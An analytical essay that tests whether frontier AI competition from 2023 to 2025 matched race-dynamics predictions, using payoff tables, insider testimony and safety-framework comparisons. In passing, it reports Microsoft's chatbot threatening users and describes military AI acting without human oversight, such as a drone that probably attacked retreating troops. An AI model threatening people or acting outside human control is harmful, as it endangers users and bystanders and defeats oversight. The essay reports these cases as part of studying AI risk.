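# Did frontier AI competition from 2023 to 2025 follow the race dynamics predicted in 2023?

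## What was predicted in 2023 and how the predictions can be tested

In a race dynamic, each developer of a technology takes less care because it expects to lose ground to rivals otherwise, even though all of them would prefer that everyone be careful. In 2023, several widely read texts applied this idea to artificial intelligence (AI), warning that competition would push companies and governments to build and deploy AI systems faster than anyone could make them safe. The companies then competed in public for three years, leaving a long record of release dates, test reports, policies and contracts. Checking the warnings against that record is difficult, mostly because the texts rarely state what would prove them wrong.

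OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and on 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, the strongest language model then on the market. GPT-4 was a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is released. OpenAI's main competitors in building such models were Google, which owned the London laboratory DeepMind; Meta; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Elon Musk announced another company, xAI, in July 2023, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also joined the competition.

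Many people in the industry said openly that the technology was dangerous. *Ethical AI Moral Judgments Swamped by Competitive Forces*, a teaching case from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, reports that more than 350 executives and engineers signed a statement in May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A race in the strict sense requires competitors like these, who see a danger but continue because they expect the others to continue.

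### The texts

The fullest version of the argument is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, June 2023), written for the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It treats an "AI race" as one of four sources of catastrophe. The paper argues that a firm that follows rigorous safety procedures will be slower and risks losing its market to less scrupulous firms, so even firms that want to take more care "are likely to be swept along by competitive pressures". They may still add safety measures, but if most of the effort goes into capability, the measures may be too weak, and the world could end up with very powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

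They offered examples from industrial history as evidence. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. Boeing, hurrying to match Airbus, inadequately tested a new flight-control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. These cases show that competition can lead companies to neglect safety. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because they were selected as disasters and leave out competitive industries that stayed safe.

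Their other example was the AI industry. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and changed its structure in 2019 to raise the money it needed to keep up with richer rivals. Safety-minded employees left and founded Anthropic, which meant to concentrate on safety research but later decided it had to sell products too. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from this that the values of employees who care about safety "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

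The chapter on military competition by Hendrycks and colleagues is about armed forces that hand decisions to machines. As AI makes combat too fast for people to keep pace, commanders who would rather keep a human in charge give up control because they do not trust the enemy to keep one in charge too. In the chapter's hypothetical example, a leader who faces a 99 percent chance of losing a war may accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid defeat. Its real-world examples are a drone that probably attacked retreating troops in Libya in 2020 without human oversight and an Israeli drone swarm in 2021. The argument does not depend on whether chatbot companies sell to defence ministries.

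Three months earlier, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) had made a historical claim, that competition "has been eroding safety." He meant that AI methods had changed, not that companies were testing less. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that a person could inspect. Its successors learned from data or from playing against themselves, and large language models picked up abilities that their makers had neither intended nor foreseen. With each step, AI systems lost some transparency, some modularity (separate parts with separate jobs) and some mathematical guarantees.

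The history is accurate, but it only weakly supports a claim about rivalry. Learning systems were adopted because they worked far better, and a single laboratory in no hurry might well have made the same switch. Hendrycks then wrote that competition "may keep lowering safety standards", because some developers would take shortcuts to gain an edge. He granted that companies have some economic incentives to make models safer, but judged that the desire for performance outweighed them.

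*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. It called for all laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Musk signed it less than four months before he announced xAI.

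OpenAI itself warned about the effects of racing in the system card for GPT-4. A system card, which some companies call a "model card", is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that racing lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. The company gave this danger as one reason it had spent six months on safety work before the launch. It also recruited forecasters, chosen for their track record in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changes to the launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. They predicted that the risk would be reduced by delaying the launch another six months, and also by publicizing it more quietly than the launch of GPT-3, an earlier model.

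OpenAI published that forecast when it released GPT-4, without the delay. This is good evidence that the company knew of the problem and had an available measure that its own advisers expected to help. It is weaker evidence of how much a delay would have helped, because the card contains no figure for this and OpenAI called its method "still experimental". The forecast also can't be checked now, because nobody can observe what would have happened if GPT-4 had come out six months later. In the same passage, OpenAI said it expected GPT-4 to affect international stability mainly by raising demand for competing products in other countries, which is easier to check.

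### How a race differs from ordinary competition

Four years before the pause letter, OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* when companies' ordinary haste becomes harmful. They started from the economists' idea of a technological race, a competition in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. If one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its rivals expect to fall behind and have a reason to spend less on safety too.

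In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game where each player chose between careful and fast development in every round. A careful round moves a player forward one step, and a fast round one and a half. A careful round earns 1 point if the rival is also careful and 0.6 if the rival is fast, while a fast round earns 2.4 against a careful rival and 2 against a fast one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize, which is worth 100 in the version of the rules restated in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Players who tie split the prize. But a player who wins or ties may lose all their earnings to a setback. The chance of a setback rises with the share of rounds the player spent going fast, up to a fixed maximum.

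Suppose the game lasts exactly five rounds and each company sticks to one choice throughout. Two careful companies collect 5 points plus half the prize, for a total of 55 each. If one company is careful and the other is fast, the careful one collects 3 points and no prize, while the fast one collects 112. Two fast companies collect 60 each. The fast companies' totals fall as the risk of a setback rises.

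| What the companies do | Expected payoff, no danger | Expected payoff, 30% danger | Expected payoff, 60% danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful (each gets) | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Careful, with a fast rival | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast, with a careful rival | 112 | 78.4 | 44.8 |
| Both fast (each gets) | 60 | 42 | 24 |

With no danger, both companies go fast and do better than if both had gone slowly, 60 against 55, as in ordinary competition. With a 30 percent danger, each company still does better by going fast, getting 78.4 instead of 55 if its rival goes slowly and 42 instead of 3 if its rival goes fast. So both go fast, and each ends up with 42 when it could have had 55. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what people usually mean by an AI race. On these numbers, it begins once the danger passes about 8 percent. Because an observer would see both companies going fast with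 or without the danger, showing that a race is on also requires evidence that they gave up caution they would have liked to keep.

At 60 percent, going fast against a careful rival brings 44.8, less than the 55 a company gets when both are careful. A company therefore does best to be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful, and to go fast if it doesn't. This is a stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. Askell and colleagues gave a rule for such choices, in which a company weighs each payoff by the probability that the rival will be careful and picks the option with the higher total. Under that rule, a company here should be careful only if it puts the chance of a careful rival above about 67 percent. At 30 percent, a company does best to go fast even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

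Writers on AI disagree about which column describes reality. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the stag hunt does when superintelligence is at stake. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to make mutual restraint stable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analysed a model in which two firms continuously adjust their speed and would both suffer the same disaster. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, either racing or restraint can be stable in a middle range, and only restraint is stable when the risk is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built until they release it. For two countries, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that both tend to accelerate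 when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

Whether AI companies race therefore depends on how dangerous they believe their products to be and how much they gain from being first, so the theory alone does not predict a race. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not bring much advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they do better than the pioneer. If that holds for AI, the pressure to cut corners is weaker than predicted in 2023.

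The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. A price war has the same structure as a race, since both firms would be better off keeping prices high, but customers gain from it and antitrust law protects it. When firms compete by cutting safety, the public shares the loss. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not abandon safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability law and wary buyers make carelessness expensive. They considered all three weak for AI in 2019, because buyers could not judge how safe a system was, much of the harm would fall on third parties, and regulators lacked the technical knowledge to write good rules.

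The volunteers behaved partly as the model supposes. The hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance were not supported. Players chose speed about as often when the maximum danger was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most robust predictor of a fast choice was a fast choice by the rival in the previous round. Falling behind also seemed to matter, though that result was significant in only one of the two full statistical models. This pattern resembles firms being "swept along", but volunteers playing for points are in a very different position from a company's board.

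### Which statements can count as predictions

Some often-quoted statements from 2023 described what was already happening. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Hendrycks and colleagues cited both men to show that the race had begun, and added that Microsoft's chatbot had threatened users within weeks. The quotations are strong evidence about the mood at one company in early 2023, but they cannot confirm a prediction that was based on them. The same applies to the pause letter's "out-of-control race", which referred to "recent months", and to the erosion that Hendrycks traced from Deep Blue to ChatGPT.

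Most of the forward-looking statements are conditional and give no dates or quantities. Competition "could" erode safety, firms are "likely" to be swept along, and militaries "might" feel pressure. A warning that standards could fall is compatible with their holding, so the record of 2023 to 2025 can make it look more or less apt but can hardly refute it. The sentence about values that "do not stand a chance" is easier to test, because it commits Hendrycks and colleagues to the view that a company founded for safety will come to act like its rivals. The opposing claim, known as a race to the top, is that a safety-minded competitor can pull its rivals toward higher standards. Either claim could prove false, and Anthropic is the obvious test case for both.

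Later readers have also derived tests that appear in none of the 2023 texts. The clearest example is whether companies weakened their safety frameworks, the published policies that say which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. No company had published a framework in June 2023 (the first appeared that September), so nobody could have predicted then that companies would weaken them. The test is still fair, because the prediction was that standards would fall under pressure, and companies later wrote their standards down in these frameworks. Military contracts with AI companies and national talk of AI dominance are also derived tests.

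Anyone who already knows what happened can choose derived tests that give the answer they want. The best protection is to define what would count against the prediction as carefully as what would count for it.

### Five tests

Release schedules seem to offer the simplest test of whether rivalry makes companies release faster. The relevant measure is the per-company release interval, the average time between one company's own frontier releases. The pooled release gap, the average time between successive frontier releases by any company in a group, can shrink just because more companies enter the market. If one company releases a model every twelve months and three others enter at the same pace, evenly spaced, the pooled gap falls from twelve months to three although no company has sped up. Frequent releases by rivals can still make a company feel hurried. The per-company interval also needs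 careful interpretation, since a company can shorten it by releasing smaller updates.

Pre-deployment testing bears more directly on the question. It consists of checks for dangerous abilities and failed safeguards that the developer or outsiders make before a model's release. OpenAI's six months of testing on GPT-4 provide a baseline. A shorter period is only a warning sign, because automated tests can do in days what once took weeks. Lost access for outside testers, missing system cards and launches before the tests are complete are stronger evidence of a race.

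The weakening share is a useful measure of how a company revises its framework. It is the share of changed commitments that the company loosened, removed or moved to another document. If a company changes 20 commitments and loosens, removes or moves 12 of them, the weakening share is 60 percent. The measure ignores new commitments, so a company that loosens a few old commitments and adds many strict ones can score badly. Additions are therefore best examined separately. The measure also counts a harmless move to another document as a weakening.

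Military contracts are the least direct test of the predictions. A contract shows that an armed force wants a company's model and that the company is willing to sell it. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that commanders would go further and hand decisions to machines for fear of an enemy that already had. Contracts are a step toward that outcome, and they also bear on the corporate argument if companies drop their own limits on military work because competitors have dropped theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote of nations that feel they must build and deploy AI quickly "to secure their positions and survive". Politicians' speeches about winning fit that description, but politicians talk this way about many industries. The speeches are stronger evidence when a government also loosens safety rules and gives the rivalry as its reason.

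Cooperation is relevant to all five tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes race dynamics, in which competitive pressure directly undermines safety, from collective action problems, which are failures to cooperate that often result from that pressure. Companies and governments did try to cooperate after 2023. Companies made voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government or to their peers with no legal penalty for breaking them. Governments set up safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Such arrangements can make each company more confident that its rivals will be careful. In terms of the payoff table, this helps in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the arrangements help only if they also change the payoffs.

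| Test | Would count for the prediction | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Per-company release intervals shorten, and executives or staff name rivals as the reason | Per-company intervals hold steady, and the pooled release gap shrinks only because more companies enter |
| Testing | Companies cut testers' time or access, omit system cards, or launch before tests are complete | Testing keeps pace with the models' abilities, and companies delay or withhold models over test results even when rivals are ahead |
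| Frameworks | The weakening share exceeds one half in most revisions, above all where a company cites its competitors | Companies mostly tighten their commitments, and keep them when a model reaches a capability threshold |
| Military ties | Companies drop limits on military use after rivals do, and armed forces hand AI systems decisions that people used to make | Companies keep their limits at the cost of contracts, and people keep the decisions |
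| National rhetoric | Governments describe AI as a contest they must win and relax safety rules for that reason | Safety rules survive the talk, or rival governments agree on limits |

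## The case that the predictions came true

The case rests on an argument about incentives and on reports from people who worked at OpenAI. Its supporters call the competition a "race to the bottom" on safety.

### The argument

Hendrycks warned in 2023 that some developers would skimp on safety to get ahead. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023, later explained why delay is so damaging in this industry in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), prepared for a US Senate hearing. She noted that developers need billions of dollars for data centres and can attract the best researchers only if they look like the most exciting place to work. A company that holds a model back for six months may therefore lose the staff and investment it needs to build the next model, as well as six months of sales.

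A company might hold back if it knew that its rivals were doing the same, but it has no good way to find out. Toner said that even governments know little about the companies' testing. She also pointed out that there are no agreed methods for measuring how dangerous a model is or deciding how much testing is enough, so a company that opened all its records still could not prove that it had been careful. A halt in training might be easier to check. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and organised the pause letter, observed that the largest data centres use megawatts of power and are visible from space. But satellite pictures don't show what a company is training in a data centre or how careful it is being.

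If restraint puts a company at a disadvantage and nobody can confirm that rivals share it, even a company founded for safety will move toward the pace of the least careful. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, made this argument when he announced in January 2025 that he had left. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his warning that a company gains little by acting responsibly because "others can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", which "pushes all to speed up". Adler was writing about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a human. On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bring forward some releases in response to a new model from DeepSeek. His statement is unusually direct evidence that a rival changed OpenAI's timetable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI dropped any safety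 work to meet the new dates.

The least careful company sets the pace for the others only if it is close enough to threaten them. A reckless developer two years behind the leaders puts little pressure on them. DeepSeek mattered because its model seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The pressure to compromise on safety should therefore grow as the gaps between companies narrow.

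### Why nobody paused

The pause letter was an early test of this reasoning. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a pause that would "include all key actors", so no company would have had to stop alone. No pause followed. In a September interview with The Guardian (2023), Tegmark said many corporate leaders had privately told him they wanted one but were "trapped in this race to the bottom against each other", and he concluded that "no company can pause alone".

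If Tegmark was right about the leaders, his account is evidence that the competitors would all have preferred to be careful together, which release dates can't show. But he named none of them, and an executive loses nothing by telling a prominent critic that he sympathises but can't act. Tegmark also had a reason to blame the structure of the industry rather than the letter. He did not treat the letter as a failure, however. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to worry about AI in public.

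In the same interview, Tegmark described the companies less sympathetically. He said everyone was driving toward a cliff in thick fog because there was "a lot of money right off the edge". He added that many of the drivers expected to gain enough power at the edge to stop everyone behind them. People with those motives might keep going even if their rivals offered to stop.

His colleague Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, left the question open at first. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), he described the companies as "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down. Companies are in a race if they are unable to slow down, but if they are unwilling, they may simply want the profits. By March 2024 he leaned toward "unwilling", writing in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies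 had if anything sped up, and that their "primary commitment is to speed and their own competitive advantage".

Another possible explanation is that executives sincerely feared some future system but thought a model slightly stronger than GPT-4 was safe enough to train. They would then have had no reason to pause in 2023, even without rivals.

Events in 2026 make Tegmark's report of private wishes for a pause more believable. Democracy Now! reported that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees at leading AI companies had asked the US government to back tools that could "deliberately pace" development. By September the companies themselves were publicly asking for someone to slow the race, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubted their sincerity and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state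 proposals for mandatory outside audits. AI was also far more capable by then, so some of these people may have come to want a pause only after 2023.

Tegmark and Aguirre both concluded that governments had to impose limits because companies couldn't stop racing on their own. Aguirre said in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (Axios, 2023) that he was "pretty hopeful" about the AI safety summit Britain was to host that November. Tegmark wanted an agency that would approve AI systems the way regulators approve drugs, and he expected a pause to follow naturally while companies worked to meet its standards. He called the problem of competition with China "overhyped", arguing that the Chinese government has its own reasons to stop domestic companies from building something the government can't control.

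### What insiders reported

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned from the company in May 2024. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems much smarter than humans. On 17 May Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. He added that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time.

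Leike complained more specifically about resources. Silicon Republic quoted him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and found it harder and harder to do crucial research. According to Lawfare, he also said the team was "struggling for compute" (processing power), although OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of the company's computing resources.

Leike is a strong witness to what resources his team got, because he led it, and to his disagreements with the leadership, because he argued with them in person. But he was not neutral, since his team would have gained from the priorities he wanted, and later that month he joined Anthropic, a competitor. He also blamed products, which even a company without rivals might favour over safety.

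Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", according to the Manila Bulletin's *A former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat'* (2024). The next day he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer reply. They wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They also argued that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* took this to mean that OpenAI would rather learn about safety while developing real products than anticipate hypothetical future systems. If so, the two sides disagreed about method as well as priorities, since Leike's team existed to prepare for such systems. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research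 groups.

William Saunders, a researcher on the same team, had resigned that February after three years at the company. In a podcast interview, he said safety work was repeatedly "rushed and not very solid" because staff had to release a new product on time, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. In September he testified under oath at the same Senate hearing as Toner. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous abilities but wrote that it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He also wrote that, for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

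Saunders saw OpenAI's safety research and internal security firsthand. He left before the disputed testing of GPT-4o that spring, so his remark about shipping dates is not evidence about that launch, although the Post reported the two together. He was also openly campaigning for regulation, and Tangermann reported that he said he had quit because he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI". He inferred from his time at one company that the same incentives "apply to the entire industry". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, responded to the Post report as a whole, saying that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledging that the GPT-4o launch had been stressful for its teams.

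In June 2024 William Saunders and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", keep important information about risks to themselves, and use broad confidentiality agreements to stop staff from speaking out. They asked the companies to allow criticism about risks, set up an anonymous channel for concerns, support open discussion, and not punish employees who go public after other routes have failed. The Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024) summed up the letter more broadly, as an accusation that the leading companies put profits ahead of safety.

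The letter supports the claim that outsiders can't verify a company's restraint, but it is weak evidence that competition lowered safety, because its signatories described no rushed tests and did not mention rivals. The signatories stood to benefit from the protections they requested. But they asked companies not to retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit", such as shares an employee has already earned, which suggests that speaking out could cost employees money. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

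Toner linked competition to safety most directly. She testified that companies face enormous pressure to "beat their competitors to market" and that in some of them the launch date determines how much safety work staff can do beforehand. At the hearing, in remarks printed in Hendrix (2024), *Transcript*, she spoke of "unrelenting market pressure to move faster than our competitors". A director sees the company's strategy and finances but little of its daily testing, and Toner did not say which launches she meant. She had also lost a bitter dispute, having voted with other directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and left the board after he returned five days later.

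People who leave a company unhappy are more likely to speak publicly than those who stay, so these accounts probably make OpenAI look worse than a survey of its staff would. The departures may also have changed the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, though he admitted that he had no inside knowledge of the boardroom dispute. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

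### What the argument still has to prove

To confirm the 2023 warnings, supporters must show that AI development was fast, that safety fell relative to the danger, and that rivalry was the cause.

Safety efforts need to be compared with danger because the models were changing. Saunders told the Senate that o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, was the first model to show steps toward biological weapons risk, since it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A company that tested such a model only as thoroughly as a harmless predecessor would have had a smaller margin of safety. That margin could shrink even if the company spent more on safety every year. Toner's point about measurement applies here too, because nobody can calculate whether safety kept up without an agreed scale for danger. Supporters have to rely on signs such as the hurried testing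 that insiders alleged for GPT-4o and later o3, or commitments that companies loosened in their safety frameworks.

The insiders' accounts give less evidence about the cause. One would also expect a monopolist with impatient investors to put products ahead of research and shorten tests to meet launch dates. Toner herself listed investors alongside competitors. Knowing whether the same company takes more care when it has a comfortable lead would help identify the cause.

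Supporters have indicated, mostly by implication, what would count against their view. In October 2023 Tegmark said that safety standards could turn the contest into "a race to the top", according to Slashdot's *Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom'*. He therefore accepts that competition can raise safety under common rules, but evidence that it did so without them would count against his view. A company that paused alone and kept its market position would also contradict him. Hendrycks allowed that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the harmful competition he described. He would be wrong if companies' ordinary economic reasons to make models safer were enough to prevent it without such coordination. Toner's criticism would not apply to a company that set a safety standard first and launched only after meeting it.

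Aguirre's claims are the easiest to check. In September 2023 he complained that companies would not say when they might slow down. That same week, Anthropic published the first safety framework, which set out conditions for halting. Six months later he made a more demanding criticism, that even companies that take safety seriously keep experimenting "until their experiments become manifestly dangerous, and only then considering a pause". A company that stopped before that point while its rivals continued would be a clear counterexample. But Aguirre did not say how many counterexamples would change his mind, so a defender of his view could still dismiss one company as an exception.

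## Two opposing cases, that competition raised safety standards and that there was no real race

Anthropic's leaders agree with Toner and Adler that AI companies compete hard, but believe competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. A second group of critics, mostly academics, thinks "race" is the wrong word for what happened. Either view could be right even though companies released models quickly and talked constantly about their rivals.

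### The race to the top

A company that considers AI dangerous needs a reason to build it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how they test its safeguards and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If several companies can build powerful AI anyway, a careful company changes little by staying out but might change how the others work by competing.

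*Don't rely on a race to the top*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a fair account of the theory, which has two steps. A company first shows that it can lead the industry while taking care. It then makes safety a selling point, so that rivals have to match it or lose business. The first step explains why Anthropic builds frontier models instead of only studying them. If it took great care but sold weak products, its rivals would learn only that taking care is expensive.

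In the two-company game, this would mean that customers change the payoffs. When the danger is 30 percent, a company gains 23.4 points by going fast against a careful rival (78.4 instead of 55) and 39 points by going fast against a fast one (42 instead of 3). If customers pay careful companies a premium of less than 23.4 points, both companies still go fast. Between 23.4 and 39, each will be careful if it trusts the other to be. Above 39, each does best to be careful whatever its rival does. Customers therefore have to pay a lot for safety, not just like it, since 23.4 points is more than two-fifths of the 55 that a careful company earns against a careful rival.

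Customers do demand some kinds of safety. The LessWrong essay concedes that when a model proves unreliable or untrustworthy, users complain and the company hurries to fix it. In one case, a chief executive promised fixes on a Sunday, "some today". Once one company finds a remedy, the others come under pressure to find theirs. But this pressure applies to faults that users notice, such as a chatbot inventing a court case. Customers can't tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or whether a spy could copy it from the company's servers. Askell and colleagues doubted in 2019 that buyers could judge an AI system's safety, and buyers still couldn't judge it for the gravest dangers.

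Anthropic's early history is better evidence of its intentions than of its influence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said the company had held back its first model, Claude, for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to "kick off a race". OpenAI set off the rush instead by releasing ChatGPT. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences", which is consistent with the 2023 warnings about what happens to a company that waits alone. Anthropic still became one of the leading developers.

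Amodei was still defending the race to the top in October 2026. By then he could also cite a four-month delay of a model called Mythos, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. A delay costs money, so it is more convincing evidence than a policy document that a company means what it says. But the Mythos delay doesn't show that any rival waited because Anthropic had.

### Did rivals copy a practice or a document?

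The main evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

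This order is consistent with rivals copying Anthropic, but there are other possible explanations. The idea came from METR, so several companies could have taken it from there. The blogger Dubach suggests in *Two Anthropics* that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar policies independently. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic and five months before the Seoul summit, so the promise companies made at Seoul cannot explain it. Nine of the twelve frameworks came after the summit, and for those the promise to governments explains at least as much as rivalry does.

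In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices in ways that would not have happened otherwise. This concession deserves some weight because CA23 considers the company's strategy deeply flawed.

METR's comparison also shows which of nine elements each framework contains. All twelve companies promise safeguards on released models, some form of oversight and periodic updates to the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight say when they would halt development. Only seven commit to testing a model hard enough to draw out its full abilities, so that a weak test doesn't make it look harmless. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 contain all nine elements. The xAI framework contains six, and it describes thresholds and procedures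 that the company "may utilize".

The elements that every company adopted are mostly the ones that slow a company down least. Thorough testing and halting take time, and fewer companies adopted them. This is a mixed result for the theory, since half the companies did adopt the more demanding elements.

Even a complete framework is a promise about a situation that had not yet arisen when the company wrote it. METR counted written commitments, and a company can copy a rival's thresholds without hiring the staff, running the tests or being willing to delay a launch. Better evidence that competition raised standards would be a company starting a new test, or holding a model until its safeguards were ready, soon after a competitor had done so. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its 2023 pledge to delay dangerous development, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in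 race with AI peers* (2026). However, California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Voluntary commitments can become legal duties, and that law would have been harder to write if no company had already published a framework.

Dubach's main objection is that Anthropic's strategy undermines itself. To influence its rivals, Anthropic has to stay at the frontier of a technology it calls dangerous, and the faster it moves, the more its case depends on rivals copying its precautions. Dubach thinks they have less reason to do so as Anthropic takes revenue and contracts from them. That is doubtful, because rivals would have more reason to copy Anthropic if they were losing customers to it over safety. The objection holds only if customers switched for better models rather than for safety.

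The 2023 warning was about how careful companies would be relative to the danger, so it could still be right even if Anthropic did make its rivals more careful. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

### OpenAI's case for small, frequent releases

OpenAI defended the speed of its releases. Altman's February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, argued that society would adjust better to gradually stronger systems than to one sudden jump. Each release would show the company how people use and misuse its models while the stakes were still fairly low, and would give the public and lawmakers time to respond. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. If the argument is right, a shorter interval between releases could be a precaution, and critics who take frequent releases as a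 sign of carelessness would be drawing the wrong conclusion.

The argument that small, frequent releases are safer is good for harms that people notice quickly and can undo. It is weaker for harms that take a year to surface, because by then the company has released several more models without learning anything from the first. Small steps also add up, so a company that makes ten updates, each 10 percent more capable than the last, ends with a model 2.6 times as capable as the one it started from, though no single update would have alarmed anyone who compared it only with its predecessor. Frequent releases are safer if the company tests against a fixed standard and leaves time to act on the results.

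Competitors also learn from releases. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson give the example of OpenAI's o1, a model announced in September 2024 that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. OpenAI's own forecasters had predicted in 2023 that delaying GPT-4 would reduce acceleration risk. Frequent releases may therefore spare the public some surprises but also speed up everyone's research.

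### Whether there was a race at all

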